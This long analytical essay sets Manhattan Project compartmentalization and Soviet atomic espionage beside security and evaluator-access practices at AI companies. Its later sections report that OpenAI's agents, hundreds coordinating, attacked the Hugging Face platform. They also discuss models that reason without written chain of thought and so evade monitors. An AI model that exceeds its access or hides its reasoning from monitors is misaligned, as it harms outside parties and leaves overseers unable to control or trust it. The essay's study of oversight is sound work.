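Most of the known leaks did not involve spying. The District's history of its security work, quoted by FAS, records more than 1,500 investigations of "loose talk" or other leaks from September 1943 onwards. Officers also took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they blamed most cases on carelessness or ignorance, but followed up every leak because a careless remark might have pointed to espionage.

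Fifteen hundred investigations is roughly one for every 400 people the contractors hired. But the District could count only the leaks that someone noticed and reported, so the actual number of leaks was certainly higher.

Compartmentalization works well against careless talk. A calutron operator who talked too much on the bus could describe only some dials, which would do much less harm than one sentence from a physicist who knew the purpose of the work.

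### No sign of Axis spies

The project's leaders expected Germany to mount a vigorous espionage campaign, but they never found one. Early in 1944 the Military Policy Committee reported that it had discovered no Axis espionage, "although there have been suspicious indications". The District also investigated about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and did not definitely trace any to enemy agents.

Japan interrupted production once, apparently by accident. On 10 March 1945, one of the bomb-carrying balloons it was releasing across the Pacific struck a power line in the north-western United States. The bombs did not explode, but the surge triggered the safety devices on Hanford's three reactors and briefly shut them down.

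Compartmentalization probably only partly explains the lack of Axis spies. An intelligence service needs people willing to help, and Germany and Japan seem to have had very few in American laboratories. The Soviet Union had many more. The Department of Energy notes that the American Communist Party had thousands of members, many of them highly educated and likely to work in sensitive war industries, and that many physicists had belonged to it before the war. Most of them never passed on a secret, but some did. The same badges, fences and need-to-know rules failed against the Soviet Union, which already had sympathisers inside the project.

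### What Moscow learned early

The District's history claimed that its officers had contained Soviet espionage, but Aftergood points out that this was mistaken. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) goes further, claiming that the government had a "huge blind spot" and did not realise that the Soviet Union was bent on stealing the bomb. This is too strong, because the officers had been breaking up Soviet contacts at Berkeley since 1943. The article also calls about 100 espionage cases "confirmed", whereas the District's history calls them "suspected".

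Soviet intelligence first heard of British and American talk about an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan District existed.

The best evidence for these early contacts comes from Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In the 1990s he took 1,115 pages of notes during two years in its archive, according to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online* (2009). The notes are his own extracts and summaries, so they are harder to check than the files would be, but they include dates, codenames and long quotations.

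In March 1942, according to *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (Vassiliev, 2007), Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, was walking a Communist acquaintance to the subway when he asked him to imagine one bomb destroying the whole city. Annoyed when the acquaintance scoffed, Hiskey said that he was working on such a bomb, that it might melt buildings for hundreds of miles around, and that the Germans were far ahead. He then regretted speaking and swore the acquaintance to silence, but the acquaintance reported it all to Soviet intelligence.

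Hiskey got a lot wrong. He later told the same friend that only the leading people saw the results of the research, which may explain some of his errors. But Moscow replied within days that his report was accurate, if exaggerated, and sent its New York officers seven questions, including how the Americans were separating uranium-235, how they would detonate the bomb, and who was designing its casing. Compartmentalization had kept Hiskey from giving a reliable account of the work, but he could still reveal that it existed and was urgent, which was enough to tell a foreign government what to look for.

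Another early Soviet source, Broda, worked in Cambridge, England, as an assistant to Hans von Halban, one of the French physicists whose reactor patents had worried Bush. Broda could read the progress bulletins the Americans sent to the British without ever entering an American laboratory. He began meeting a Soviet officer in January 1943, and in a plan that August the KGB described him as its main source on the bomb in both Britain and the United States. Groves could decide who read a report in Chicago or Tennessee, but once a copy reached Cambridge, he depended on British rules and British judgement of the people there.

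### The known informants

Historians have identified four Soviet informants at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass became publicly known in 1950. The third, Theodore Hall, was exposed in 1995, when the government released Venona, the Soviet cables from the 1940s that American codebreakers had deciphered. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) used FBI files and Vassiliev's notes to identify the fourth as Oscar Seborer.

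Other informants worked elsewhere. Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer, was almost certainly the unnamed agent the FBI uncovered in Chicago in 1944. FBI agents saw him meet Hiskey, who had moved there from Columbia. When the FBI secretly searched Adams's New York apartment that year, it found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from George Koval, another Soviet military intelligence agent, or from Seborer.

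| Informant | Post | What the job gave access to | What the Soviets received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist with the British mission; New York from December 1943, Los Alamos from August 1944 | Theory of the gas plant, then of implosion | Gas plant data by mid-1944; the implosion design in 1945 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Research for the plutonium bomb | Data on implosion and on uranium separation, 1944–45 |
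| David Greenglass | Army machinist in the Los Alamos explosives division | Shapes of the explosive charges and how workers cast them | Information on the bomb and part of its trigger, 1944–45 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician; Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos from December 1944 | The circuit that fired the detonators, and test instruments | Something about the bomb, but nobody knows what |
| George Koval | Worked at Oak Ridge | Work at that site | Possibly the Oak Ridge notes found in 1944 |
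| Russell McNutt | Engineer | Plans for an Oak Ridge plant | Plant designs, during the war |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in the Canadian project | Reactor research | Reactor data and 162 micrograms of uranium-235; exposed in 1946 |
| Clarence Hiskey and others in Chicago | Staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory | Work at that laboratory | "Considerable technical information" by April 1944 |

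Few of these people could see much of the project, but together they covered uranium enrichment, reactors and bomb design. Soviet intelligence could therefore assemble pieces from different sites, which the District had tried to prevent.

### How Fuchs got in

Klaus Fuchs had been a Communist activist in Germany before he fled the Nazis and settled in Britain. He became a British subject and joined the British bomb programme. When he landed in the United States on 3 December 1943, the Americans did not run their own background check.

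After Fuchs was arrested, the FBI reconstructed how he had been cleared. On 11 December, eight days after he arrived, the British sent Groves a list of people, including Fuchs, who had passed a "special clearance". Britain required this of anyone joining the bomb work, even those already cleared for other secret projects. The District apparently never investigated Fuchs or any of the other British scientists. It accepted Britain's clearances, as Britain accepted American ones.

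The FBI wrote this account in 1950, when it had good reason to blame someone else. But the rest of its file makes the account plausible. In April 1943 the FBI had agreed not to investigate anyone connected with the project unless military intelligence asked it to. It did not receive Fuchs's name until March 1944, after it had asked Groves for details of the British mission. The District never asked the FBI to investigate him.

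An American check might not have kept Fuchs out. By September 1949 the FBI knew that his name appeared on a captured German list of Communists and Soviet agents, but probably no one in Washington had that document in 1943. Another clue was in the United States, where Fuchs had a sister whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party in Cambridge, Massachusetts. But Groves had just cleared Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother were former Communists, because he needed him. Groves also needed British theorists, and rejecting one of them would have meant telling an ally that he did not trust its word.

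The Atomic Energy Commission made the same choice after the war. In November 1947, at Britain's request, it cleared Fuchs by letter to attend a conference about which wartime information the governments could release.

### When Fuchs began

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's history, Fuchs first passed what he knew to the Russians in June 1945 and continued until his arrest in early 1950. Later evidence contradicts both the start and end dates of his spying.

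In 1949, while trying to identify an agent called "Rest" in deciphered Soviet messages, the FBI found that Fuchs had written a paper that Rest handed over, apparently in June 1944. Fuchs was in New York then and had not yet been to Los Alamos. Another deciphered cable, sent from Moscow on 10 April 1945, discusses information from him on magnetic enrichment. The June 1945 date may have been meant to cover only what he learned at Los Alamos, but the April cable makes even that doubtful.

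Fuchs had begun spying in Britain. *Spies* (2009), a history that Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev based largely on the notebooks, traces his first offer of information to his time there. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a January 1944 report to Soviet military intelligence, which says he had already supplied calculations on fission and the creation of a uranium bomb. If the quotation is accurate, he was an experienced informant when he arrived. He seems to have stopped meeting his courier early in 1949, about a year before his arrest.

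Stricter compartmentalization at Los Alamos could not have prevented leaks that began in Britain and continued in New York.

### How Hall volunteered

In 1944, at 19, Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York on his own initiative and offered his help. According to the KGB file, he said that the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing. Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he thought the Soviets should know about it and follow the progress of the work, so that no one could blackmail them at a peace conference.

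Late in life he said he had at first meant to tell them only that the bomb existed. This fits poorly with the earlier statement, since someone who wants a government to follow an experiment has to keep reporting on it.

Compartmentalization could not have changed Hall's mind, and understanding the purpose of the work was part of his motive. Oppenheimer had argued that people who understood the project would better see why it had to be secret, but Hall understood it and concluded the opposite. Someone who thought he was helping to make a gasoline catalyst would not have had that reason to visit the Soviets. Still, Los Alamos could hardly hide the purpose of the work from the physicists designing the bomb.

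### What stricter compartments could have kept from them

Fuchs worked under two different systems, so his case helps test whether compartmentalization stopped spies. In New York he was a theorist on the gas plant and advised Kellex, the company designing it. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he did not yet know about implosion, the Hanford reactors or the use of plutonium in weapons, and the information he gave his courier was mostly about gaseous diffusion. He agreed with a suggestion that he would be more useful in England than at Los Alamos. The archive suggests he may have thought bomb design had no interesting problems left, in which case compartmentalization nearly kept a Soviet spy out of the most valuable posting in the project.

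Fuchs learned far more at Los Alamos, but both his job and the rules had changed. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, describes him as one of the very few people who thoroughly understood how the material in an implosion bomb flows under pressure. He learned this by working it out. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, told the FBI that Fuchs never tried to draw confidential information out of his colleagues and "really did not have to do much questioning". Even need-to-know rules would have allowed Fuchs access to the implosion theory, because he needed it for his work, so Groves could have kept it from him only by keeping him off the problem.

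The laboratory's openness let Fuchs learn about work beyond his own. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend technical meetings that brought several divisions together, and Carr thinks he knew at least something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. Victor Weisskopf, another physicist at the laboratory, told the FBI that Fuchs could have helped the Soviets most by telling them which lines of research to ignore. Someone confined to a single task would have found this harder to judge. But much of this was obvious from the job itself, since after August 1944 everyone Oppenheimer moved to implosion could see which design the laboratory was prioritizing.

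The cases of Greenglass and Seborer show how compartmentalization at Los Alamos could limit what a spy learned. As far as anyone can tell, neither belonged to the scientific staff, so the laboratory's policy entitled them only to the information their tasks required. Greenglass knew the shapes of the explosive charges, and Seborer knew the electronics that set off the detonators simultaneously. Carr judges the information available to each man to be about equally valuable, and much less valuable than what Fuchs knew.

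Seborer's case is still uncertain. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had passed information from him to the Soviets, claimed that Seborer had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". According to a 1947 KGB message, however, his group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have reported to military intelligence before the KGB took over the group in 1945, in which case both statements could be partly true. In January 2020 *The New York Times* argued that he probably knew more than the other three and had played a crucial role in the Soviet bomb. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, replied that nothing in the records supports this. Carr has the better argument because Seborer's known jobs were so narrow, but those jobs indicate only what he was supposed to see.

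The rules were also looser in practice. Staff could leave a safe open during working hours as long as an authorised person was watching it. A technician can also infer much from his own equipment. In 1956 the FBI asked the Atomic Energy Commission to check several statements about Seborer, including one that he could have figured out how the bomb worked. The Commission's local security chief passed them to Ralph Carlisle Smith, the laboratory's former patent officer, who saw only fragments of the FBI's report. Smith replied that in Seborer's last division, even someone with limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have deduced the basic idea of implosion.

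In the cases outside Los Alamos, the informants seem mostly to have passed on information from their own work. McNutt had plant designs. The District already divided its blueprints and could have divided them further, but someone still had to have each piece. Nunn May worked on reactors in Canada and gave the Soviets reactor data. Hiskey, who talked about the bomb, was helping to build it. Denying these men clearance would have protected more information than further restricting what they could read.

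### Was the openness of Los Alamos to blame?

Los Alamos is easy to criticize for lax security. Groves had warned that its colloquium was a major security hazard, and the two most damaging spies were both the kind of scientists allowed to attend.

Soviet intelligence also got secrets from informants at Berkeley, Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the rules were stricter, so spying did not depend on openness. Openness could only have increased how much each spy learned, and there is some evidence that it did.

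In May 1945 the KGB's New York office sent Moscow a report from Hall on methods of separating uranium isotopes. Hall worked on the plutonium bomb, so this was probably outside his job. The April 1945 cable on magnetic enrichment suggests the same about Fuchs, whose own work had been on gaseous diffusion. Neither cable shows where the men got the information. Groves had forbidden speakers at the colloquium to discuss engineering details from Oak Ridge, so Hall and Fuchs may have learned it from reports or friends. They seem to have learned things at Los Alamos that a strict need-to-know rule would have kept from them.

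Fuchs and Hall, who did not know about each other, both described the same implosion bomb, which let the Soviets compare their accounts. The Soviets had to consider that a stolen design might be wrong or planted by the FBI, and the leaders of their project had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. The Department of Energy calls Hall's data an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of it.

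This is probably the most serious harm that free discussion at Los Alamos caused. Fuchs would have known the design under almost any rules, but Hall was a junior physicist, and a stricter laboratory could have confined him to his own experiments. He could still have told Moscow that Los Alamos was working on implosion, and perhaps have confirmed a few measurements, but he would have been much less able to vouch for the design as a whole. Nobody has shown how much of what he passed came from his own work, so any estimate of the harm is a guess.

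Los Alamos let scientists talk freely among themselves in exchange for isolation from the outside, but the isolation also failed. Richard Feynman, who thought he was probably Fuchs's closest friend there, told the FBI that Fuchs could easily have gone into Santa Fe. Fuchs had his own car, and Feynman was making almost weekly trips to Albuquerque to see his wife. The fence and the censors could stop an indiscreet letter, but they could not stop someone who was allowed to leave from passing on what he remembered.

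Listening to people's conversations would not have exposed Fuchs either. The physicist Martin Deutsch recalled that in 1944 and 1945 almost every scientist at Los Alamos discussed whether to tell the Russians about the bomb, and that some thought scientists should do so without asking Washington. Fuchs was the only one he knew of who stayed silent.

The end of the war did more than counterintelligence to cut off the flow of information to the Soviets. In its 1947 message, the KGB complained that it had fewer opportunities to learn about the bomb because Hall, Greenglass and Seborer had changed jobs. They had left the project after the war, as had thousands of other people.

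### How much time the Soviets saved

David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that the spies saved it two or three years. Michael Gordin is less sure in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). He argues that the stolen data took so much work to check that it may have saved Soviet scientists no time, though he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

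## What does the wartime record suggest for AI companies that divide their knowledge?

Soviet scientists took about four years to check and rebuild what Fuchs and Hall had described, and they needed their own reactors and plants to do it. A thief who copied a modern AI model could skip nearly all of that work, because a trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files, and a copy works as well as the original.

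Some AI companies try to reduce the risk of theft partly by limiting what each employee can learn, as Groves did. Any lesson for them from the Manhattan Project is an inference from a single wartime government project.

### Tents at OpenAI

The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had adopted "information tenting", which limits employees to the projects they have clearance for. Staff working on o1, a model then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues also admitted to the project. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI also separated the teams' code and data, added fingerprint scans, and blocked internal systems from the internet by default.

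Tenting applies the need-to-know rule, and it drew a complaint familiar from the Manhattan Project. SiliconANGLE reports that tenting slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said the company had since become better at giving people access to only what they needed. These accounts are anonymous and include no estimate of the time lost.

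The changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular incident. Tenting could not have prevented distillation, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. The Manhattan Project did not face this risk, because the public could not use its product.

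OpenAI apparently divided its code less than its projects. In November 2026 a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express reported that the company stored most of its code in a single repository. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository did not contain the model weights. Both accounts could be true if the company restricted access to its most important projects and left much of the rest open.

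OpenAI's monorepo was so large and complicated that an intruder would once have struggled to find anything in it, but AI agents can now search that much material. Intruders can also use AI to get in. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the monorepo in less than 72 hours. They used models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic to help them take over employees' accounts. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code.

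### The hidden recorder

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, employees often discussed confidential research and product plans in the room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The complaint alleges that he used an internal productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives' meetings.

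The allegations remain unproven. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the authorities have not publicly established any foreign government's involvement. Alfozan's lawyer denies foreign subterfuge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

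Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authorisation to enter the room. If they are right, restricting the meetings helped somewhat, because he had to plant a device that other people could find. But the company's search tool may have helped him choose the room. The Manhattan District checked even its letters to the draft authorities for this kind of indirect clue, and a company calendar can contain far more.

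### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute was about the secrecy of a model's internal design.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but also worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

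The company began looking for the source of the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom the staff suspected of being the leaker, which he denies.

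OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that the lack of approval was not the only reason for the dismissals.

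The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni had been arguing inside the company for an industry agreement to keep models' reasoning visible. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it. Korbak had been working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the logs.

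Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the deciding evidence is confidential. OpenAI may have proof it cannot publish, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. If Wang's account is accurate, though, the company left her with access she neither needed nor wanted, which is a failure of compartmentalization.

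### What evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given outsiders wider access than most wartime visitors to the bomb project had. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, were working inside the company as embedded evaluators, with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures from them. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic told staff that information about architectures carries a high risk of leaking.

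Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows more to a few evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. It is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
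| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

These terms followed a dispute over who would control the reports. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

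Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports but redacted confidential information.

In November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

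Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the information was "commercially sensitive" and could show others how to go faster.

The study does not show how the new terms for embedded evaluators will work, because it began under an older arrangement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that none of the companies' redactions were important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The study's subject probably explains much of the difference, since a rival would especially want to know what was making Anthropic faster.

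### How the two settings differ

Like the Manhattan Project, AI companies have researchers who want to discuss their work and managers who fear that a foreign government will benefit if they do. The companies differ from the project in several ways that affect how useful compartmentalization is.

| | Manhattan Project | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief could use | A bomb design, but only with plants to make the fuel | Weights, as soon as the thief has enough chips to run them |
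| What limits the pace | Mostly uranium-235 and plutonium by 1945 | Research, data and computing power |
| Where staff can go | The Army could draft a suspect and choose his posting | Staff can leave for a rival |
| What else secrecy protects | The project's freedom from Congress and public debate | Commercial value |

Computer chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of them. But running a trained model takes far fewer. Stealing a model's weights is therefore more like stealing a finished bomb than a blueprint, except that the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

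### Would compartments slow an AI company?

The designers of the uranium gun could have lost weeks to secrecy without delaying the bomb, because they were waiting for enriched uranium. An AI company may have less slack. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would seriously slow Anthropic within the next 12 months, though it said it might have missed some. If METR is right, a month that a research team loses to secrecy could delay the next model by close to a month.

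That estimate combines one wartime schedule with one assessment of one company. The blogger thezvi also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most here.

Compartments could hold back more work at companies that use AI agents. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be much too high. But an agent that can't read another team's code can't notice that the team has already solved the problem the agent is working on. Abelson's columns and the calutrons should have been combined sooner, but nobody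 who knew about both thought of it. An agent with access to information about both might have suggested it.

An agent with that much access would also be an excellent target for a thief, as Lavender's patent office would have been.

Some AI leaders no longer treat every delay as a loss. Groves wanted the bomb as soon as possible, whereas Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety measures could catch up. Even for someone who agrees with him, tents are a poor way to slow down, because they delay safety research along with everything else and don't slow competitors that don't use them.

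Competition still pushes companies to put speed ahead of security. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Groves faced a similar choice over Oppenheimer and also put speed first.

### Would they stop an insider?

Fuchs could give the Soviets the implosion design because his job was to work on it. A researcher who designs a new AI architecture must also know it, so no need-to-know rule can hide it from her. This finding probably applies well to AI companies, since it depends on what a job requires and not on the technology. However, the evidence comes mainly from the few spies who were eventually identified.

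Model weights are easier to protect than ideas. Fuchs could not work on implosion without understanding it, but a researcher can use a model without being able to copy its weights. A company can therefore restrict access to the weights to very few people and machines without preventing much useful conversation. A training method or an architecture is harder to contain because an expert may be able to remember the important part and use it elsewhere.

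AI companies have a reason to compartmentalize knowledge that the Manhattan District hardly had, because their employees can leave for competitors. During the war, no competing American company was trying to hire physicists away from Los Alamos to build its own bomb. An AI researcher who joins a competitor is unlikely to forget everything she learned. Limiting what she knows reduces what she can pass on, even unintentionally.

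Intruders are an even stronger reason to compartmentalize. A thief who stole Fuchs's badge would not have learned what he knew about implosion, but someone who takes over an employee's account can read whatever that employee can. Compartments limit what an intruder can read, even when the whole staff is loyal.

Open discussion is also easier to steal now. At the Los Alamos colloquium, a spy had to be in the room or ask someone who had been there. AI companies hold many of their discussions on Slack, a messaging service that can store what people write. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, so the details were evidently in those channels.

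In late October 2026 a security startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic user account records. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defences.

An AI company that copies the free discussion at Los Alamos without the isolation takes more risk than Oppenheimer did. No company could fence in staff who live in San Francisco or censor their mail, so it has to rely more on limiting access to documents.

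Dividing documents does little to hide a secret that fits in one sentence, such as Hiskey's remark in 1942 that he was working on a bomb. Rivals could likewise learn what to try from a report that a less readable design makes a model more powerful. Pachocki's worry about a race suggests he took that possibility seriously. But the link between readability and power also matters to anyone who judges a model's safety by reading its reasoning.

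### Do safety staff need the secrets?

If another team changes an AI model's architecture, someone who monitors the model's chain of thought could be as unaware of a danger as the chemists at Oak Ridge were. The model might do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and the monitor would keep reporting nothing suspicious. Outsiders might not know that the check they rely on had become weaker.

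There is no public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI, and its research leaders say they agree that models should remain monitorable. The comparison with one wartime plant identifies a risk but does not show how likely it is at an AI company.

Feynman could explain the danger at Oak Ridge without explaining the bomb. A company could tell its safety staff and evaluators how much reasoning a model does without written steps, while withholding the rest of the architecture. This might also give METR much of what it needs at Anthropic.

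Evaluators who cannot see the architecture would still have to trust the company's description of it. They would be in a weaker position than Oak Ridge's engineers, who could rely on Feynman because he understood the physics and had inspected their plant himself. To address this, the company could let one evaluator examine the architecture under stricter conditions and tell the others only whether the description is accurate.

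People who change a safety system also need to understand it. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. Secrecy apparently did not cause this problem, but the Oak Ridge lesson still applies, because someone who alters a sandbox without knowing which setting contains the model could remove that protection by accident.

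One inspection would probably achieve less at an AI company than at Oak Ridge. Segrè could recognise a dangerous bottle because physicists already understood slow neutrons. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. A company has more reason to show evidence to several people when those with access disagree about what it means.

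### Who checks the people at the top?

The five congressmen who toured Oak Ridge in 1945 had two days and little technical knowledge. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research also planned to spend two days at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. Less expert visitors might have missed the gaps and gone home satisfied, as the congressmen did.

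Today's evaluators can also publicly disagree with the companies they evaluate, which nobody outside the Manhattan Project could have done with the project in 1944. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and published its view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

But the companies choose their evaluators and control their access. METR and Redwood said they stood by their findings on Hugging Face and praised the access they eventually received. They also said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. Groves's superiors depended on him for information in much the same way, but they could at least dismiss him.

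Commercial secrecy makes this harder to fix. When a company removes a passage, readers cannot tell whether it would have helped an attacker, helped a competitor or embarrassed the company. McCandlish gave two reasons for Anthropic's redactions. Both may be sincere, but he was speaking for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps readers see the gaps. Companies could also give a separate reason for each redaction and have an outside auditor check those reasons. Nobody tried such an audit on the Manhattan Project, so the wartime record contains no evidence that it works.

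AI company employees who disagree with their leaders have more options than the Chicago scientists had. Groves could hold back Szilard's petition, but the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They did so only after losing their jobs. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but unexplained departures probably had much the same effect on the calutron operators.

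Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees can deal with auditors. Such rules would protect secrets as well as employees, because people who are unsure of the limits may say too much or nothing at all. Under Anthropic's instruction for METR, unlike the wartime agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos, staff should share information by default unless it falls into a closed category. That default is better suited to finding problems nobody has thought to list.

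### Stricter compartments or a wider view?

Some AI researchers called for tighter security before OpenAI introduced tenting. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after that year's break-in. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

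That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called for much stronger protection of model weights and research secrets. It records what one former insider feared in 2024, but it is a poor guide to the companies' security today. OpenAI has since adopted tenting and other controls, although the Hacktron break-in suggests his general worry was reasonable.

The best case for stricter compartments comes from recent events. Intruders can take over accounts, AI agents can search a whole repository, and a company cannot take back model weights once someone has copied them. Agents can also misuse their own access, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The wartime record offers some support too, because David Greenglass, who knew only part of the implosion design, was a much less valuable spy than Fuchs.

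The Hugging Face attack is also a good argument for letting some people see everything. Hundreds of agents worked together, so an investigator who could read only one agent's transcript might have missed the coordination. Limiting each safety researcher to one part of the system would make this kind of problem harder to find.

A company can address much of both arguments by restricting each kind of secret differently. Very few people need to copy weights, and most agents do not need access to every project. A small group of safety staff, with at least one outsider, could then see the work in all the compartments. Compton asked for something similar in December 1942. The few men who had a wide view of the Manhattan Project were mostly responsible for finishing the bomb, and they overlooked the use of Abelson's columns. This suggests that an AI company's group should include people who are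 not responsible for releasing the next model, though this is again an inference from one project.

Such a group would be a serious risk if the company chose its members badly. Fuchs was able, discreet and hard-working, and would probably have qualified. The company could prevent members from copying the documents they read and require two people to approve any access to the weights, but neither measure would stop someone like Fuchs from remembering what he had read.
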